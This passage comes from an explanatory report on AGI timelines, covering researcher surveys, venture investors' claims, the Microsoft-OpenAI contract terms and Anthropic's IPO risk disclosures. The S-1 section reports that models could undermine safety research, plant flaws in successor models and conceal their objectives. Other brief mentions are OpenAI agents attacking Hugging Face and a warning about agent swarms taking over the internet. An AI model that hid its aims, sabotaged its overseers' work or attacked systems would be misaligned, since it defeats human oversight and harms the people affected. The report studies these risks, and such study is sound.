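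Memory is a more practical problem. Training sets a model's internal numbers, which normally stay fixed while people use it. A model can use what someone told it an hour ago if the text is still in its input, but it doesn't get better at the job as a new employee would. According to The Decoder's summary, the AAAI report lists this lack of continual learning among the main shortcomings, along with weak long-term planning and no organised memory of past events. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave similar reasons on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 for thinking that useful AI agents that can work like an employee were about a decade away. He thought the problems were difficult but solvable.

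Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel the following month that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every trick. Another student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever later clarified that he expected scaling to keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

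François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes how developers patch the same weakness. Language models tended to give the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about choosing between three doors, even when the puzzle had been changed so that this answer no longer made sense. Developers corrected particular failures, but small changes to the wording could bring them back. According to the book, more than 25,000 people work full time on reviewing such failures and supplying better answers. Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues more broadly in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that models succeed because people have already done most of the work by turning each problem into a form that a machine can handle.

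Finally, Live Science cites projections that AI developers will exhaust the supply of human writing suitable for training by the end of the decade, and that training on the output of other models could make errors accumulate.

### Why existing methods might be enough

The case for scaling rests on a regularity that researchers have measured. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computing power used in training grows. With *L* for the error and *C* for computing power, their result is approximately

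*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore leaves about 89% of the error (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power (2^20 ≈ 1,000,000). Optimists point out that the improvement is predictable and that small reductions in error have brought large gains in what models can do. Sceptics reply that the improvement is very expensive, and that the formula predicts errors in guessing text, not the arrival of any particular ability.

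There is also a historical argument for scaling. Michael and colleagues describe the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human expertise. On this view, researchers who say that AGI needs linguistic rules or symbolic logic may soon be proved wrong in the same way. But the lesson only supports general methods over specialised ones, and doesn't guarantee that the current general method is enough to reach AGI.

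Researchers at the labs also hope to get around the data shortage with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. The model produces its own practice material, so developers need problems with checkable answers more than they need additional human writing. Programs and proofs can be checked automatically, which helps explain why progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to check automatically whether a business strategy was wise. Karpathy also finds the method crude because it uses the final result to judge every step, so it strengthens even the bad steps in an attempt that happened to succeed.

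Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work even if nobody found better ones, provided that companies collected enough of the right data. If that means a large collection of exercises for every occupation, the labs can work through the occupations one after another, and the result could be worth a great deal of money. Sutskever and Chollet would say that such a system had been trained for each job separately and still couldn't learn a new one. Douglas and Sutskever could disagree about whether to call the result AGI even if they agreed about what the next few models will do.

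### Do reinforcement learning and agent software count?

Whether later progress refutes the 76% depends on what respondents counted as "current AI approaches". AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) treats current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and includes reinforcement learning among them. By that standard, a model that improves through reinforcement learning is evidence for current approaches.

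The AAAI report supports the same conclusion. It discusses "large reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and it cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on such a model. Respondents could therefore have had these models in mind. But many people use "scaling" to mean only training bigger models on more text. Russell, quoted in TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*, was careful to say that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. Someone who shared that view could welcome reasoning models as the new idea that scaling had lacked.

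Agent software is harder to classify. It runs a model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser, and keeps notes that the model can read later. None of this changes the model, and all the parts are familiar, so it fits AI Impacts' definition. Yet the notes partly substitute for the memory that the model lacks, and a language model that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic system in the way that many AAAI respondents recommended. If such a combination reached AGI, the labs could reasonably say that existing methods had worked, and believers in symbolic AI could reasonably say that neural networks had needed help.

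### What has happened since March 2025

Nothing short of AGI can prove the 76% wrong, but some of the reasons people gave can be tested. Live Science reported that respondents pointed to flat benchmark scores and to OpenAI not having released its rumoured GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and scores on many benchmarks have risen steeply.

ARC-AGI-2 is a good example because Chollet designed it to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. The puzzles used for official scoring are not public, so models can't have memorised the answers. They may have practised on many similar puzzles, as Sutskever's first student does. Even so, anyone who thought in early 2025 that existing methods couldn't handle unfamiliar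 abstract puzzles was wrong, at least if reinforcement learning counts as an existing method.

Roitblat's argument is also weaker now. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they must have worked out many steps that no person had given them. The objections about continual learning and the physical world have held up better. A high score on grid puzzles doesn't show that a model can learn a job over several months, and LeCun was still making his case about robots and cars in October 2026.

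In December 2025, members of the team behind the AAAI report discussed its AGI chapter in a video panel, but AAAI does not appear to have repeated the survey in 2026, so it is unclear how many of the 76% have changed their minds. The closest substitute is the Cybernews poll that October. The 23 respondents who said AGI already existed must think existing methods were enough to reach it, by the poll's fairly easy definition. The results don't show whether the other 80 expect scaling to lead to AGI.

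## What do venture investors say they expect?

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks only venture investors when they expect AGI, though AI researchers have answered similar surveys repeatedly since 2016. The evidence on investors consists of two polls of mixed conference audiences and the public statements of investors who chose to speak.

### Two conference polls

In November 2025, the organisers of the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco ran an anonymous poll of their audience. The technology journalist Alex Heath reports in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* that more than 300 people took part. Founders of AI companies were the largest group, followed by investors, other industry professionals such as engineers, and journalists. Heath reports only the combined results, so the investors' views can't be separated from those of the founders, who usually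 have even more at stake in AI.

For the AGI question, the organisers asked in which year an independent committee of experts would declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that such a committee would make that decision. The most common answer was 2030.

Heath gives median answers to the questions about money, but only the most common answer to this one, which can be far from the median. If 60 of 300 people chose 2030 and the other 240 chose various later years, 2030 would be the top answer even though 80% of the audience expected a later date. A respondent might also expect AGI in 2028 and allow two years for the committee to decide. Heath accepts that the committee complicates the answer, but thinks 2030 may suggest a lack of faith in near-term progress. That may be true by this audience's standards, but 2030 is still 12 years earlier than the HLMI date that AI Impacts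 got from researchers in December 2024.

Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* describes the audience as "a bit more restrained when given anonymity". Its example is a poll in which respondents expected OpenAI's revenue to grow by only $10 billion in 2026, from about $20 billion. If investors are more cautious in private, their public statements overstate what they expect. But the speakers and the poll respondents were mostly different people, and conferences tend to invite enthusiasts to speak.

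*AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025) quotes two investors who spoke enthusiastically on stage. Elad Gil, who invests on his own, said it may be right to keep investing in the companies that build the largest models "if you think they can still be 5 or 10x bigger". His condition is about the companies' size and doesn't mention AGI. Ilya Fushman of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins said that a rising technology is "always a bubble". Renbarger and colleagues point out that both investors had an interest in promoting what they owned.

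Heath recalls that AGI was a major theme of the first summit, where a founder said "we're going to be dead" by the time OpenAI released GPT-10. By the third, there was little talk of AGI, and most speakers were discussing how to win customers.

The 2026 spot poll, in which 80% of respondents saw a bubble, is even less useful for estimating investors' timelines. Newcomer again brought founders and investors together, and seeing a bubble doesn't imply a particular timeline, since shares can be overpriced even if AGI is two years away, or cheap even if it never comes.

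### What Sequoia means by AGI

Two months after the summit at which hardly anyone discussed AGI, Sequoia Capital announced that it had arrived. The firm's definition, "the ability to figure things out", has three ingredients:

- Knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training. Sequoia credits this with the success of ChatGPT in 2022.
- Reasoning, which a model does by using more computing power while it works on an answer. This came with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024.
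- Iteration, which means working for a long time, noticing mistakes and trying something else. Sequoia thought that Claude Code and other programming agents had crossed this threshold in the few weeks before the essay.

The essay illustrates the definition with a founder who asks an agent to find someone to promote his product to software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, which don't reveal who is good at the work. It turns to conference talks on YouTube, checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter, and looks for people who have been posting less than usual and may be unhappy in their jobs. It narrows the list to three people, rules out two, and drafts an email to the third, all in 31 minutes. No single step is difficult, but Sequoia is impressed that the agent changes its approach when one fails. The essay doesn't present the story as an actual test.

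Sequoia disclaimed any technical authority and admitted that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. Its practical test, which it credits to the investor Sarah Guo, is whether you can hire an agent. Its examples include two companies it has invested in: Harvey, whose software does the work of a junior lawyer, and OpenEvidence, whose software does the work of a medical specialist.

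According to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026), the two partners also used the announcement to warn founders against assuming that AGI would solve their problems by itself, because existing systems were already good enough to build important companies with. This would be strange advice if they meant AGI in the researchers' sense, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the founder's job.

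Grady and Huang had sounded quite different 18 months earlier, in July 2024. Their Sequoia essay *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* relayed the view of Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, that "Scale is not all you need." They could reasonably reply that the new ideas have since arrived, because two of their three ingredients came after that essay. But they also seem to have loosened their standard for AGI. In 2024 they suggested that a truly general intelligence might need a certainty in its reasoning that language can't provide, while their 2026 definition allows for agents that make things up.

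Sequoia has since repeated the claim. At its April 2026 conference, recorded in *AI Ascent 2026*, Huang changed the names of the ingredients to models, tools and harnesses (agent software). *AGI時代正式降臨 紅杉資本定義「AI代理經濟」*, a Chinese-language report of the talks by 鉅亨網, gives a more usable version of the test, in which an agent is equivalent to AGI for commercial purposes if it can accept a task, recover from its failures and persist until the work is done.

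### The briefing to Boston College

According to Beliūnas, Grady dated AGI to November 2025 in his 15-minute recorded briefing to Boston College's investment committee because Claude Code and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model had then shown that agents could do long, complex work on their own. He compared the opportunity to the $10 trillion to $20 trillion services market rather than the $650 billion software market.

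The larger market follows from the definition. Software companies sell tools to lawyers, but a company whose agents can finish legal work can charge for that work. But Grady had recommended much the same strategy long before he thought AGI had arrived. In June 2024 he advised finding a services industry and equipping it with AI, according to Newcomer's *Lessons from Past Technology Waves*. He thought a pause in model improvements might be good for customers, who were tired of rewriting their instructions for each new model. He said Sequoia's limited partners mostly wanted to know whether generative AI would ruin the software companies the firm already owned. So the services argument doesn't depend on AGI, and it would be a mistake to treat an investment based on it as a bet on AGI.

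The college may already have had money in Sequoia's funds. Grady studied there, and on his Sequoia profile page, *Pat Grady*, he writes that proceeds from Sequoia investments helped to fund his tuition. A wish for more of the college's money could explain a confident pitch, but not why Grady picked November 2025 over, say, 2028, since a client might well prefer to hear that the best was still to come.

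Grady also told the committee that valuations in seven recent Sequoia deals had risen about 31-fold on average within a month. It's hard to see how news about AI could justify so large a rise so quickly. The gains may be real, but they mostly reflect how the deals were arranged and how much the next buyer would pay.

### From half an hour to a century

Sequoia's essay says that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026, and that the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every seven months, according to METR's measurements. It forecasts that, if the trend continues, agents will handle a full day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

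Going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day is a 16-fold increase, which takes four doublings of seven months each, or 28 months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the eight-hour mark would come a year earlier. The table assumes a 2,000-hour working year and starts from January 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date at seven months each | Date at four months each | Sequoia's date |
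|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | May 2028 | May 2027 | 2028 |
| A year | 12 | January 2033 | January 2030 | 2034 |
| A century | 18.6 | Late 2036 | Early 2032 | 2037 |

Sequoia's dates are about right for its assumptions, and even slightly cautious, but it doesn't say what standard it means by "reliably". It must have had a stricter one in mind than METR's usual measure, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. By that measure, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Opus 4.5 about 320 minutes, more than ten times Sequoia's starting point. METR also reports results for 80% success, but even that would be a poor record for an employee. If a day's work consisted of 16 half-hour tasks, each depending on the one before, an agent that had an 80% chance of completing each one and never repaired a mistake would finish the day's work about 3% of the time (0.8^16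 ≈ 0.03).

The essay also seems to mix two kinds of time. METR's figures measure how long tasks take skilled humans, whereas the 31 minutes in the recruiting story is how long the agent took. A person might need two days for that search. An agent can also run for hours on something a person would finish in ten minutes.

Nobody has a single task that would take an expert a century, so that part of the forecast needs some interpretation. One of Sequoia's examples is cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials. A working century is about 200,000 hours, which allows an hour for each trial. Many copies of an agent that could reliably do an hour's work could share most of that job, so it requires a lot of computing power more than an agent with a hundred-year time horizon. Redesigning the American tax code, another of Sequoia's examples, is harder to divide because a change to one part affects the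 others.

### Marc Andreessen's announcement

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also thinks AGI has arrived, but he dates it slightly later. In an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast that his firm posted on 20 May 2026, he said that AI had crossed the threshold "about three months ago" (around February), according to ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots*. The date is probably approximate, because ForkLog links the claim to four models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.3), and Gemini 3 was already available in 2025.

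ForkLog notes that Andreessen presented his claim that AGI has arrived as his own assessment and cited neither a scientific definition nor an industry consensus. Neither he nor Grady named a test that a model failed one month and passed the next, so their disagreement over whether AGI arrived in November or February can't be resolved.

His firm's page for the interview, Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, carries a notice that podcasts express the views of the individual and not of Andreessen Horowitz. It also summarises him as arguing that AI is less a replacement for people than a way to give each person abilities that used to require a team of experts. Andreessen's two claims don't contradict each other, since even machines that met the HLMI standard might mostly be used to help people, but he seems to be describing something much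 less drastic than that.

### Sceptics who keep investing

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, is the firm's most prominent doubter about AGI dates. His *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, weeks before his colleagues' essay, predicted a "Year of Delays" for both data centres and AGI. He wrote that talk of AGI in 2027 had been common in Silicon Valley, but the new consensus was "in the 2030s, at earliest". He was describing other people's views but evidently shared them, since he thought anyone hoping for a sudden leap was likely to be disappointed.

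The timing may explain part of the contrast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, followed by a sudden shift in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent explosion in AI capabilities. Cahn was writing near the end of the sceptical period. But he and his colleagues could also both be right, because he didn't define AGI and they defined it very loosely. If AGI means a machine that can do nearly everything, an agent that can find a job candidate in 2026 is consistent with AGI arriving in the 2030s. Either way, saying that Sequoia believes AGI is here oversimplifies the firm's views.

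Cahn is best known for asking where AI revenue will come from. In 2023 he estimated that expected revenue would fall $125 billion short of the amount needed to justify each year of spending on AI infrastructure, as he recalls in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*. To calculate the revenue needed, he starts with Nvidia's yearly sales of data-centre chips and doubles them to cover the other costs of a data centre, such as energy. He then doubles the result so that the companies paying for the computing power can earn a gross margin of 50%.

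By 2024 the required revenue had reached $600 billion. *Lessons from David Cahn*, a collection of his arguments, gives later figures of about $840 billion in June 2025 (assuming Nvidia's sales would reach $210 billion a year) and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. In December 2025, Cahn put actual AI revenue at only tens of billions of dollars a year.

These figures aren't a forecast about AGI. Someone who expected AGI within three years might think $1.5 trillion was easily achievable, and Cahn acknowledged in July 2026 that programming tools had made the path to revenue clearer. But he rejects using AGI to avoid the question, and has warned against the delusion that "we're all going to get rich quick, because AGI is coming tomorrow".

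Cahn is nonetheless very optimistic about AI start-ups. In the same essay that predicted delays, he expected some of them to grow from nothing to $1 billion in revenue, and he didn't think fading hype would slow customers down. A delay in AGI is mainly a risk for the technology giants, because the data centres they are building may be out of date when it arrives. Start-ups that rent computing power would benefit from a glut, because rents would fall. A venture investor can therefore think the AI industry is spending far too much and still want to buy shares in the companies that use what it builds.

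Mike Collins, who runs the venture firm Alumni Ventures, declines to forecast. In *5 Things I Believe About the Future of AI*, Collins (2026) writes, "Nobody knows". He stops listening when people claim to know exactly what will happen, whether they predict a singularity in three years, give an 8.5% chance of extinction, or dismiss the whole thing. He recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and that investors made the opposite mistake a few years later.

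Some of Collins's examples of overconfidence are less overconfident than others. Someone who gives extinction an 8.5% chance is admitting to a lot of uncertainty, even if the decimal point is unwarranted. Refusing to give any number also has a drawback, because nobody can compare Collins's view with that of a researcher who says 20% by 2039, or check later whether he was right. He does predict that AI's effects will be "slower than the hype, bigger than the skeptics". The delay comes from institutions. A hospital has to consider patient records, legal liability and overworked doctors, and a better model doesn't remove any of these concerns.

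Alumni Ventures invests heavily even though its founder, Collins, doesn't know when AGI will come. He looks for companies built around AI, and also for companies whose advantages should last however capable the models become, such as Impulse Space, which moves cargo between orbits. Holding both is sensible given his uncertainty, because the first group should do well if models improve quickly and the second should survive whether they improve or stall.

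None of these investors is betting against scaling. That would be difficult for a venture fund, because it makes money when companies grow and has no practical way to profit from a private company's decline. The closest it could come is backing a company with a rival method, such as LeCun's AMI Labs, but it might own shares in OpenAI as well.

### How much of the gap is about words?

Sequoia and the AI Impacts surveys use such different definitions that their dates can't be compared directly.

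| | HLMI | Sequoia's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Every task, except those where being human is an advantage | No stated minimum |
| Physical work | Included | Absent from the examples |
| Quality | Better than human workers | Good enough to finish the job, with some failures |
| Cost | Lower than human workers | Not part of the definition |
| Human help | None | A person sets the task and manages the agents |
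| Stage of development | Feasible, even if nobody uses it | Already on sale |
| Date | 50% chance by 2042 | November 2025 |

Sequoia's standard is more demanding than HLMI in only one respect: customers can already buy what it describes. In every other respect, HLMI is much harder to reach.

Physical work can't account for most of the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes it, yet the median expert on its panel still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, even assuming that it arrives this century. The requirement to beat top professionals in every office occupation probably matters more. In the panel's view, an agent can be excellent at programming and good at recruiting and still be decades away from that standard.

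Some researchers agree with Sequoia that AGI already exists when asked about a definition closer to its own. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said so, though the poll's definition was still stricter than Sequoia's, which is the ability to figure things out. Nobody seems to have asked researchers whether AI can do that. Many would probably say yes, but add that it isn't what they mean by AGI.

The two sides have made almost the same forecast on one question. Sequoia's extrapolation is that agents will reliably complete a day of expert work by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If "reliably" means about 80% success, the gap that had looked like a quarter of a century is two years for the experts and zero for the superforecasters.

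Sequoia and the expert panel disagree again about later years. Sequoia's trend line reaches a year of expert work in 2034, and a machine that could do that across office jobs would come close to the institute's definition of AGI. The panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Sequoia gave no probability that the trend would last that long, but called it the one exponential curve to bet on. Most of the experts evidently expect either that the trend will slow or that long software tasks will be a poor guide to other work.

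Sequoia's partners also expect something much closer to HLMI in the future. At the April 2026 conference, Konstantine Buhler said that machines would take over 99.9% of the world's cognitive work, according to 鉅亨網, and the talk ended with the expectation that work would be unrecognisable in ten years. That would be 2036, six years before the researchers' date for HLMI, though Buhler's target doesn't include physical work. This forecast is a fairer comparison with the researchers' date than Grady's November 2025.

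## What do contracts and share prospectuses say about AGI?

A contract clause that transfers money when AGI arrives is better evidence of belief than a speech, because it binds the people who sign it. But outsiders can't infer much from the clause about how likely an investor thinks AGI is unless they can also see what the investor got in return.

Suppose a technology company buys rights to a lab's models that it values at $20 billion, and a clause cancels those rights if AGI arrives. If the company sees a 2% chance of AGI arriving in time to trigger the clause, the clause costs it $400 million on average, and it will sign if the lab improves the rest of the deal by at least that much. At a 30% chance, the clause would cost $6 billion. An observer who knew the size of the lab's concession could divide it by $20 billion to get an upper limit on the probability the company assigned. But parties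 to real agreements negotiate dozens of terms together, so nobody sees a separate price for this one. The lab may also want the clause for reasons other than money. A charity that thinks no company should own AGI might insist on it even if it considers AGI very unlikely.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. OpenAI later explained on its website that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology that fell short of AGI. The board would decide when AGI had arrived. Declaring AGI would have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology, and OpenAI's charter defined AGI so vaguely that the two companies could easily have disputed the decision.

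In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. By this test, a very popular office assistant could count as AGI, while a machine with all of a scientist's abilities might not if it cost too much to run. The test protected Microsoft's investment and should not be treated as either company's view of what AGI is.

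Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated in October 2025, when OpenAI became a more conventional company. They announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and the Cerebral Valley summit based its poll question on this requirement. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner. Once the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and some exclusive rights. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point, or in 2030 if that came first.

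Most of what remained of the AGI terms disappeared in April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excluded AGI | To 2032, including models made after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Excluded AGI | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030 whatever happens, up to a cap |
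| Who decided whether AGI had arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | No longer affects the payments |

### Why the companies dropped the clause

Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, compares statements by OpenAI and Microsoft. On 27 February 2026, the companies jointly said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. On 27 April, they said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reach the same conclusion.

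The change might look like evidence that OpenAI no longer expected AGI before 2030. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from the same week. On annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion. If OpenAI had been sure that the panel would verify AGI in 2028, it would have been agreeing to about two years of payments that it could otherwise have avoided.

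In return, the companies capped the total payments at an undisclosed amount, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft (2026) said the new agreement was meant to give both companies flexibility and certainty. A payment that depends on a panel's verdict about a disputed concept makes either company harder to value, whatever investors think of AGI. The timing also suggests that bargaining mattered more than beliefs about AGI. The clause was removed two months after it was described as "unchanged", in a period when many experts were starting to expect faster progress.

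Microsoft now has less reason to fear AGI than it did under its original terms with OpenAI, when it would have lost its rights once AGI arrived. According to The Decoder, it will now profit mainly as a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it should gain if AGI makes those shares more valuable.

### OpenAI's warning and Amazon's money

OpenAI warned its early investors that it would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also limited the first investors' profits to 100 times what they had put in.

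The warning shows that OpenAI took seriously the possibility that an investor could be right about AGI and still have little use for the returns, but not how likely OpenAI thought this was. It also had a practical purpose, since a company whose controlling board puts a mission ahead of profit has good reason to tell investors so before they can complain. The investors accepted the warning but also negotiated a share of future profits, which they would probably not have done if they had expected money to become useless. OpenAI has since replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares.

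Amazon said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft. The Information reported that $35 billion of this could depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving AGI. The companies announced only that the $35 billion would follow when certain conditions were met.

If the report is right, Amazon could owe the money without AGI, because an OpenAI stock market listing would be enough. OpenAI was already expected to list, so the AGI condition may have added very little to the chance that Amazon would have to pay. The condition would be much stronger evidence of Amazon's beliefs if it were the only trigger. Amazon would also be funding a large customer for its chips, which gives it a reason to invest that doesn't depend on AGI.

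### What Anthropic tells investors about the pace of AI

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and published its prospectus, known as a Form S-1, on 26 October. It has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks.

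Anthropic tells investors that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy, with a greater effect than industrialisation or electricity (KJZZ, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). It also tells them that its business depends on releasing new models quickly. An earlier draft of the filing said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026).

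Anthropic also lists this speed as a risk, warning that its models could improve faster than it can make them safe, partly because they help to build their successors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with the wrong aims could therefore damage the work meant to catch it, or introduce flaws into the next model. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe.

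Anthropic says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with little supervision. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The passages that reporters and commentators have quoted don't give a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's staff are more specific elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Amodei warned in September that AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet within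 six to 12 months. These are personal statements, and investors can't treat them as promises by the company.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The closest thing to an AGI forecast in Anthropic's prospectus is in an amendment. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and on 10 November it told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, traces how the wording changed. A Romanian report, Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, describes the same reversal.

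| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models |

One of the two ways to meet the threshold is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is narrower than AGI, but many people would expect AGI to follow soon after. In a technical document dated 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to do this.

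The other way is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of this doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic can meet this test by observing or expecting such a doubling, and in November it relied on expecting one.

If the pace doubled and stayed there, AGI would be eight years away instead of the 16 suggested by the 2042 date in the AI Impacts survey. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the researchers surveyed had probably already allowed for AI's help, and the faster pace might not last.

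Outside evidence gives Anthropic's claim some support. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the company's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's forecasts for future models remain confidential, and it didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Investors can learn from the amendment that the company expects AI research to speed up, but they can't work out an AGI timeline from it.

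### Why the risk section is so long

American law lets investors sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important, even if they can't prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers warn about almost everything because a missing warning could cost the company billions, while an unnecessary one costs very little. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

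The law also helps explain the missing dates. American companies have some legal protection when they make forecasts, but the main statutory protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. If Anthropic had promised AGI by 2029 and failed to deliver it, shareholders could have quoted the promise in court.

Given Ritter's point, the number of pages is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. But a comparison with SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and listed in June, suggests that convention doesn't explain everything. SpaceX took 38 pages to describe its risks, though AI is a smaller part of its business. Wang and Soni also write that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk", because Anthropic was asking investors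 to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same document too reassuring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Like Ritter, he regards most of the text as standard material, but he objects to how Anthropic words the few passages that matter.

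Both readings fit the filing's purpose. Anthropic has to warn investors about threats to their money, so the filing describes a disaster mainly as something that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing tells the public little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic also wants to sell shares, which gives it a reason to use the mildest wording its lawyers will accept. The extinction warning therefore shows that Anthropic considers the risk serious enough to disclose, but not whether it thinks the chance is 0.1% or 25%.

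The amendments are more informative than the general warnings. A company can get into legal trouble for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so when Anthropic changes "may" to "have", its assessment has probably changed.

Mowshowitz also argues that using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, shareholders are betting on rapid AI progress even if they don't realise it. But they may be buying because today's models already do useful work, which is the reason Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures gives. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months.

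### What has happened to the offerings

Some investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in October, but lowered their estimate to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. Such a large change in response to ordinary financial information suggests that these investors weren't relying on AGI alone.

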